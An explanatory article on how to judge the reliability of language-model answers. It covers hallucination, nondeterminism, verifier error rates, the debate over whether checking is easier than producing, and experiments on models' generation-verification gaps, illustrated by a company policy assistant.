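# Evaluating the Reliability of Answers and Predictions from Generative Models

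## Generated answers, predictions and what counts as right

A generative prediction system, such as a large language model, produces its output by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and some forecasting tools work this way. Their output usually reads well whether or not it is true, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs another way to find out which answers are right.

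### From a question to an answer

In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. In the textbook's toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

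A model answers a question using the same loop. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue for an answer, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once "Charles" is added, "Darwin" is even more likely. The loop doesn't involve looking the fact up. Some products add a search engine, but the pages it finds are just added to the text the model predicts from.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the answer never changes.

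In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 outputs were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the type and number of processors, and finds them worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the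 early tokens can grow into a different chain of reasoning. Some models also ignore the temperature setting without giving an error message, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

A biography of Feynman can say "Queens" or "New York City" and be correct either way, because Queens is part of New York City. Other variations include errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. An answer can also be repeated and still be wrong. Over ten trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

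A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. Hallucinations are troublesome because they are plausible. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three chatbots' answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" One expanded it into a term from statistics, one into an investment fund traded in New York and one into a shopping scheme. All three answers were wrong, though nothing in their grammar showed it.

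The training explains why fluency and truth can come apart. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then to follow instructions, then to produce the kind of response that people prefer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that these methods have no way of enforcing that the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the birthday paper for general readers, adds that the text used in the first stage carries no labels for true and false. (Why spelling nevertheless comes out right more often than birthdays is a statistical question.)

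Readers' own judgement does little to protect them from wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers with explanations from three models, all now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates were too high, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment that separately varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct and whether a label gave it high or low confidence. The label affected readers' ratings of accuracy about as much as correctness did. Ratings averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones, and the averages for high and low labels were also 3.77 and 3.62.

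### When the truth becomes available

How hard it is to do better than those readers depends on the kind of output. Evaluators can check some outputs now, such as a sum with a calculator or a quotation against the original book.

A forecast can be checked only after the outcome is known, which may be too late for the decision it was meant to inform. A company can't check a January prediction of March's sales until April, when it has already ordered its stock. If the forecast is a probability, a single outcome isn't enough to judge it, since a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. It takes many such forecasts to check whether they are calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance.

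For other outputs, the truth already exists but takes a lot of time or work to establish. Confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy or months of follow-up. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and someone has to trace each one. Scientific discovery is an extreme case because models can produce candidate solutions far faster than experts can read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) focuses on this case.

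Some outputs have no agreed standard for what counts as right. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a short story is good without either being mistaken. Counting how many readers prefer it to another story may be useful, but the count measures readers' preferences rather than the story's quality.

A single output often mixes these kinds. A market report might contain figures from last year's accounts, a prediction of next year's profit and a theory of why sales fell, all in elegant prose. It is better to mark each of these separately than to give the whole report one mark.

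When an output can be right or wrong, evaluators mark it against the ground truth, which is the correct answer or the best available record of it. These records contain mistakes. OpenAI estimates in *Introducing SimpleQA* that about 3% of the data in its test of short factual questions is wrong. Some tests have many more errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of airline customer service in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When only the 26 sound tasks were counted, the models' measured accuracy was markedly higher. The models also looked less overconfident, because the faulty keys had penalised them for answers that were both confident and correct.

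A reference answer is a known answer given to whoever marks the output. In SimpleQA, a language model marks each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", mostly by comparing two short texts, the new answer and the reference answer. Without a reference answer, the marker has to work out the truth, which may be as hard as answering the question. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, fall between these cases. A Sudoku grid may have several valid solutions, so *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) checked solutions against the rules of the puzzle rather than a stored solution.

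### Nine thousand right answers

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers staff questions about policy, such as how much parental leave a new father gets or whether a taxi from the airport counts as an expense. It answers 10,000 questions a month, 9,000 of them correctly, but nobody knows in advance which 1,000 answers will be wrong.

The correct answers are already in the policy documents, but looking them up takes time. At five minutes an answer, checking everything would take more than 800 hours a month, roughly the full-time work of five people, who could answer the questions themselves instead.

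The assistant's 90% accuracy could come from very different patterns of error. It might always be right about leave, expenses and travel, and always wrong about pensions, in which case the company could send pension questions to somebody else. Or it might have a 90% chance of being right on every question, each time anyone asks. Two colleagues who ask the same question would then have an 18% chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one, and the company couldn't solve the problem by sending one topic elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two patterns. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability, which for them includes consistent results and stability when a task is reworded, improved only a little.

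An assistant can be consistent without showing which of its answers are doubtful. It might give the same 1,000 wrong answers out of 10,000 every month, with no sign that anything is amiss. A second assistant with the same 90% accuracy would be much better for most purposes if it flagged 1,500 answers as uncertain and all 1,000 wrong ones were among them. Staff could then use the other 8,500 answers without checking them, which would cut the reviewers' work by 85%.

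How much an error matters depends on whether someone checks the answer before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. The policy assistant looks like the first case, but if an employee books a flight based on a wrong travel rule without checking it, the assistant has in effect acted alone.

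### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is any person, program or model that decides whether an output is right. A language model used as a verifier is called a judge. Lu and colleagues represent the verifier as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Since the answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for an invented verifier that checks all 10,000 of the assistant's answers.

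| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | True positive: 8,100 | False negative: 900 | 9,000 |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive: 200 | True negative: 800 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 8,300 | 1,700 | 10,000 |

Two rates describe the verifier, and each comes from a single row. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts:

true positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 8,100 ÷ 9,000 = 90%

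The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

true negative rate = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%

The columns show how often each verdict is correct. Of the 8,300 accepted answers, 97.6% are right, a clear improvement on the 90% for all answers. Of the 1,700 rejected answers, 900 are right, so more than half of the rejections are wrong. This happens even though the verifier is fairly good, because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

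Both rates are needed to judge a verifier, because the share of its verdicts that are correct doesn't show how well it catches errors. This verifier is correct 8,900 times out of 10,000, or 89%. One that accepted everything would be correct 9,000 times but catch no errors.

In practice, true positive and true negative rates can differ widely. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. True positive rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. On one class of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers rejected every attack designed to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid work. People can err in the opposite direction, by accepting too much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) scores human users with the same two-by-two table and finds that those who saw a model's reasoning accepted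 more of its correct answers and more of its incorrect ones.

Which error is worse depends on the use. In scientific discovery, valid solutions may be so rare that rejecting one is the worse error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* therefore proposes first keeping false rejections below a low limit, and only then filtering out as many bad candidates as possible. For the policy assistant, a false acceptance is probably worse because it gives an employee the wrong rule, whereas a false rejection takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time.

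Before paying for any verifier, the company should ask whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, both in theory and in experiments with models and people. Then it needs a sample of answers labelled by hand, with the errors sorted by cause. It can use those errors to identify likely checks that the policy documents can supply directly, and a judge may be able to take on some of what remains. The company should then test whether the assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy and whether its answers stay consistent when someone repeats or rewords the question. Only after these tests can it decide which answers to send straight to staff and which to send to a person first.

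## Arguments on whether checking is easier than producing

The policy assistant's reviewers take about five minutes to check an answer, roughly as long as they would take to answer the question themselves. A verifier is worth using only if checking takes less effort than producing, or if it succeeds where producing fails. Many people in AI expect checking to be easier for most tasks, partly because of puzzles whose solutions are easier to check than to find, and partly because of the P versus NP problem, an open question in computer science.

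### Sudoku, factoring and NP

A person solving a sudoku tries digits and backs up when they lead to a contradiction. Checking a finished grid only requires reading 27 groups of nine cells (the rows, columns and boxes), confirming that each contains the digits 1 to 9, and comparing the grid with the printed clues.

The difference between checking and producing is far larger for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. A computer can confirm the two factors in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible, and RSA encryption relies on this difference.

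Computer scientists compare solving with checking using two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a sudoku of any size has a solution is in NP because a completed grid is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any problems outside P. Most computer scientists think it does, but the question was still open in December 2026.

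The difference between producing an answer and checking one is search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who has a verifier can also produce answers, slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each one. For a four-digit PIN, this takes at most 10,000 tests. For a 20-digit code, a machine that tests a billion candidates a second could need about 3,000 years, even though each test is still instant. The P versus NP problem is whether an algorithm that can inspect the checking procedure could always avoid such a search.

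The conversion also works the other way when a question has only one right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that a reliable producer can then verify an answer by answering the question itself and comparing the two. So checking such an answer never needs to take much more effort than producing one. This method fails when there are several right answers, because a mismatch no longer proves an error.

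The argument from NP is much weaker when the answer is "no". A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a sudoku has none. Cook asks in the post how anyone would know that they had looked hard enough, though some problems do have certificates of infeasibility. Reviewers of the policy assistant's answers face the same difficulty. They can check a claim that section 12 covers home internet by reading that section, but they may have to read every policy to check a claim that none covers it.

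There is also a question of whether NP is the right comparison for a factual question at all. Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem, which has little bearing on a five-minute lookup. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore separates the computational advantage of checking from a factual one, which resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. A model that verifies a fact may only have to choose between "true" and "false", whereas a model that produces one has to get a whole sequence of tokens right. This is a plausible reason to expect an advantage, but only measurements can show how large it is. (In one such measurement, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models checked steps of hard mathematics correctly more often than they wrote correct ones.)

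### Wei's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard various tasks are to do and to check. Building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. At the opposite extreme from the website, a proposal such as a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to state but years to test.

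Wei adds that preparation can move a task along this range. A competition maths problem becomes trivial to mark once the marker has an answer key, and a good set of test cases does the same for many programming problems. Wei lists five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
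4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, and not just sort them into right and wrong.

Wei presents these as the properties that make it easy to train AI on a task, and calls the connection "verifier's law". The first four also describe a task that is easy to check. The fifth matters to someone training a model, but much less to a company that wants to know whether an answer about parental leave is right.

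The policy assistant does badly by this standard. Most of its questions have agreed answers, but each check takes minutes and a reviewer can do only one at a time. The company could make checking easier by writing reference answers to its hundred most common questions. This would not help with the diet, because the only way to get a reference answer is to run the trial.

The Instagram example is also less convincing than it looks. "Does it work?" was easy to answer partly because it left out properties that are hard to check, such as security. A layperson can see that a photo has uploaded, but not that the site stores passwords insecurely.

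Wei's main evidence for the law is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But researchers pick benchmarks that are easy to score, and Wei accepts that hard-to-score ones would be unlikely to become popular. AI's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that nobody could turn into a benchmark.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

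John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), makes a similar complaint about NP itself. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth concludes that the usual intuition amounts only to the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy.

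Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Producing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. A commenter under the post suggests a less extreme example that reverses the factoring problem. Anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone given only the product seems to have to factor it to check that it has exactly two.

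A reply associated with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses examples from everyday work. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. These examples are relevant because they resemble the situations in which people delegate work. The halting example, on this view, is about borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making a twelve-inch one, but very hard to judge whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches passes. In practice, the person judging asks for a taller pile. Someone who receives a baffling program can likewise ask for one that obviously halts.

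I think the right to send work back is the most useful idea in the exchange.

Requiring the producer to supply a proof with the answer can make checking easier. Another commenter points out that the checker for an NP problem receives such a proof, whereas Wentworth's checker receives only the program. If the producer has to supply the two primes as well as their product, the checker only has to multiply them and run two quick tests that they are prime. The company could similarly require the assistant to quote the rule behind each answer, and reject any answer without one.

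Sceptics respond that checking gets much harder when somebody is trying to fool the checker. Peer review feels easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error or fraud. Defenders of secure software have to look everywhere because an attacker needs only one hole. Christiano's side answers that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that a true report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm, by carrying out the attack if necessary. Entries to the underhanded C contest, which hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once someone had pointed out the trick.

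That is good evidence about holes that someone has found. As another commenter objects, it does little to show that none remain, which is what a user of the software wants to know. The fact that few people can name a trick that defeats all checking isn't reassuring either, because a successful trick would go unnoticed.

The policy assistant's developers trained it partly on people's preferences, which may favour answers that look right. Its remaining errors could therefore be hard to spot, even though it has no reason to hide them. When it quotes a rule, a reader can easily confirm that the rule exists and supports the answer, but will still find it hard to confirm that no other rule overrides it.

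### Staying within what one understands

A producer also has more choice than a checker. Programmers can write code using only the features they know well, but a reviewer has to understand whatever features they used. It is hard to verify that a user's HTML is harmless, so many websites accept only a simpler format that can't express anything dangerous.

This advantage disappears when the form of the answer is fixed. Every completed sudoku is a grid of 81 digits, so the checker never has to handle an unfamiliar form of answer. The advantage also shrinks when someone else picks the question. The policy assistant can keep to familiar topics only if it is free to decline questions about others.

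A mathematical model called language generation in the limit shows how producing can be easier than checking. An algorithm sees a sequence of correct strings from an unknown language and has to produce new correct ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) recounts an earlier result that, for any countable collection of possible languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making mistakes. Yet it may never be able to identify the language, which it would need to do to judge every string. The algorithm can succeed by producing strings only from a safe part of the language, which in some cases is a vanishing share of the whole.

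Panigrahi and colleagues then let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever, at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with that error rate but no lower one. This shows that more examples can't always lower the error rate, but it doesn't predict the rate for any real model, because the collections are uncountable and artificial.

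Other results suggest that checking is easier. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) constructs a class of problems in which an algorithm can efficiently learn to tell right from wrong, but no efficient algorithm can learn from right examples to generate new ones. This result assumes that a certain kind of digital signature is secure. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a language model was trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The model accurately distinguished right cycles from wrong ones but couldn't produce a single right one, even for the networks it had trained on.

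So there is no general ranking of the two tasks. A definite result needs a narrower question.

### The Is-It-Valid theorem

Kalai and colleagues narrow the question by using one model for both jobs and counting only its errors, not its time or effort. They start with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. The Is-It-Valid problem is to classify each text as one or the other. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors. Half of the test examples are valid texts drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

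Any language model can attempt this problem, because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The theorem relates the classifier's mistakes to the model's own:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
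- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model places above the threshold, add up their probability according to the model, and do the same according to the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two totals.

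The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is labeling an error "valid". Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must give it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice its test weight to err.

The classifier can also label valid texts "error". Twice the weight of these mistakes equals the total probability of texts below the threshold in the training distribution. The model's total for these texts differs from this by at most δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

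Birthdays show how tight the theorem's bound can be. For one person there is one right date and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore labels every date "error", which is correct for the random wrong dates and incorrect for the true one, so err_iiv is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

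Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. The classifier can then separate valid texts from errors, so its error rate, err_iiv, is small, and the theorem doesn't imply that the model must make errors. A model can still fail at a learnable task because it represents the task badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting letters, which is hard for models that process tokens rather than single letters.

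The inequality implies that a model that can't tell valid texts from errors will produce errors. But a model that can tell them apart may still produce many, as the one trained on Hamiltonian cycles did.

### Facts that appear only once

To apply the theorem to a collection of facts, one needs to know how many of them the model could not have learned. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements should be about people whose birthdays never appeared.

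*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) first used the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to put a lower limit on hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions and abstention. If 20% of facts such as birthdays appear once, a base model (one trained only to predict the next word) should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The errors come from the birthdays that never appeared, since a model could memorise the ones it saw once.

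The "about" covers some correction terms. With N training examples, the full result is that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once. With a billion examples and δ at zero, 20% becomes roughly 19%. With a million, it falls to less than 8%, so the simple version is reliable only for large collections. The limit can't be much higher than 20% either, because a simple calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest achieves about that rate.

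*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which varying the amount of novelty in the training data changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicted.

The limit is uninformative for the capitals of countries, because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. But models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, and the theory gives little reason to expect these errors, since most publications appear in several places. Both papers offer other possible explanations, such as limits on what a model can store.

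Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that neither giving up calibration nor training on more data is enough by itself for a model to avoid these errors. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their setting, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps making new statements.

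Their result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can use the rules to work out that "572 < 120523" is true even if it has never seen that statement.

### Base models, abstention and the cost of checking

These theorems concern base models, so they don't prove that chatbots must always hallucinate. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more accurate. The original OpenAI preprint describes a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

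The inequality allows for this through δ. Suppose that a model always replies "I don't know" when asked for a birthday, while the training data always gives the date. The model never makes an error. But it puts all its probability on a reply that the training data never contains, so δ is 1 and the lower limit on errors drops below zero. (The same authors also propose changing how tests score abstention, so that models have less reason to guess.)

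The theorem is about statistical difficulty and doesn't cover how much work a check takes. To confirm a stranger's birthday, a reviewer has to consult a register, just as they would to find the date themselves. The classifier's test is also easier than a reviewer's job, because its wrong examples are random errors, whereas a reviewer sees the errors the model produced, which tend to be ones it rated as likely. A low err_iiv therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model could catch its own mistakes.

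Unlike in the birthday case, the right answers for the policy assistant are in documents that the company can give it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about a text it has been given, since checking answers against the text could filter out the mistakes. If the assistant has the right policy pages and still gets 1,000 answers wrong each month, the once-seen-facts limit doesn't explain the errors. The company would have to look for other causes, such as an outdated page, a misread exception or a search that returned the wrong policy.

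## Experiments on models that produce and check answers

The Is-It-Valid theorem implies that a model which can't recognise errors will make them, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model checks answers better than it produces them. Researchers measure this by having a model answer a set of questions and then mark answers to the same questions. The difference between the two scores is the generation-verification gap. Some published studies find that models score higher at checking and others find that they score higher at answering, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the test.

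### Early results and three kinds of gap

Early studies gave little reason to trust models as checkers. *The Future of Facts* reports that in 2023 West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox", in which models produced answers better than they verified them. *Hard2Verify* recounts that Huang and colleagues and Stechly and colleagues found in the same year that models had trouble correcting their own mistakes on hard reasoning problems. Later results were more mixed. Lu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues (2025) in which models could improve their own Sudoku answers by checking them, but not their answers to factual recall questions. All these models are old now, but the difference between Sudoku and factual recall still needs explaining.

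*The Future of Facts* suggests that researchers have been using one name for several different gaps. Sudoku is an example of the computational gap described earlier, and recall of facts is an example of the factual gap. There is also an aesthetic gap, as when a reader can see that Shakespeare is good but couldn't write like him. Models show something similar when they prefer a stronger model's output to their own but can't match it. Nobody can compute a true positive rate for an aesthetic gap, because there is no ground truth. Factual gaps are the easiest to study because a researcher can trace a fact to the sentences the model learned it from, whereas skill at reasoning seems to draw on examples scattered throughout the training data.

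A computational gap also depends on how much computation the check takes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task about reading frames, the stretches of DNA that a cell could translate into protein. The models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. Some invalid candidates pass several quick tests and fail only on a longer scan, so a quick check may be incomplete. Checking was harder for networks of resistors, where models that couldn't reconstruct the network made systematic errors even after working at length.

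### Facts that no model had seen

A factual gap is hard to study with real facts because nobody outside the developer, and often nobody inside, knows how many times a given fact appeared in a model's training data. *The Future of Facts* avoided this problem by using 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The study trained eight models on ten versions of each fact, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

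The training text contained only statements. In the test, each model had to name the cure, judge the right cure and judge a wrong one. The verification score was balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so random guessing would score 50%.

In all eight models, the ability to check answers developed before the ability to produce them. At one stage, a model could judge a proposed cure well above chance but could hardly ever name the cure itself. More training usually closed this gap, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers usually use to track learning, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

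The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and those that had trained on the facts for longer.

In a last experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact and trained the models on only the new version. The models began to produce the new answer instead of the old one, but accepted both when asked to verify them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It is understandable, because the new sentences include no statement that the old answer is wrong. Similarly, a new travel policy may give the new taxi limit without mentioning the previous one, so a model trained on both versions could give staff the right limit and still approve an answer that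 uses the old one.

These models were small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they learned the facts from short, clean sentences after their main training. The experiments did not test whether a much larger model learns facts in this order from ordinary text.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Only OpenAI and Google could run that experiment on their flagship models, so the researchers used real facts that the web covers to different degrees. They tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which both now have successors, on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The S&P 500 gets the most coverage and the lottery numbers get the least. For the verification questions, they altered the true value slightly, for example by changing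 an index value by up to 2%.

The pattern resembled the one in the small models. With little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify answers. With more coverage, they could verify answers but often not produce them, and with a lot of coverage they did both well. The models reached this last stage earliest on recent events and share prices, and never fully reached it on lottery numbers.

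A model that checks answers better than it produces them can help settle disagreements. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob give different scores for a game and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of such disputes and only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. It accepts both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

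The overall average gaps in *The Future of Facts* are less impressive, at 28 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with wider gaps for the smaller models in each family. These figures do not subtract chance, which matters a great deal here because a model that guesses will almost never produce the right basketball score but will get half of the verification questions right. If a model knows a share p of the facts and guesses at random on the rest, its balanced accuracy will be p + (1 − p)/2. The last column below applies that formula to each model's production score.

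| Model | Right answers produced | Balanced accuracy when verifying | Expected from knowing those answers and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Every model is within two points of what guessing would produce, except Nano, which did worse than chance. The formula also explains the wider gaps in smaller models, because a model that knows less has to guess more often. There is still a factual gap, though. Averages over three kinds of fact and more than twenty years may understate it, because they include many facts that a model knows thoroughly or not at all, where the researchers expect no gap. For the NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4's balanced accuracy was 84%, while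 knowing half the scores and guessing the rest would give 75%. So it did recognise some scores that it couldn't produce, but its real advantage was nearer 9 points than 34.

The models also differed in when they declined to answer. Nano refused most of the production questions on the less covered subjects, which was sensible since it got none of them right, but it never refused to verify an answer. A company that relied on refusals to identify subjects a model knew too little about would get no refusals from the same model used as a verifier.

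The researchers also looked for the multi-verse state using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. For GPT 5.4, the effect was stronger for past weeks, as expected if old answers linger. Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to accept songs from later weeks as from earlier ones, which looks more like ordinary confusion about dates.

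### Solving the problem in order to check it

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model succeed at checking solutions. Each of 15 models attempted 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models then marked samples of one another's solutions, half right and half wrong where possible, without seeing a reference answer. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and the other was GPT-4o, so the main results come from models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

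They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems, but their true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions they rejected, showed no steady trend with difficulty.

The verifiers' written reasoning suggests why. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, the method described earlier for turning a producer into a verifier. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability of this is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, answered correctly. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, concluded that Bob had to pick one particular ball, calculated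 the probability as 1/5 and rejected the correct solution.

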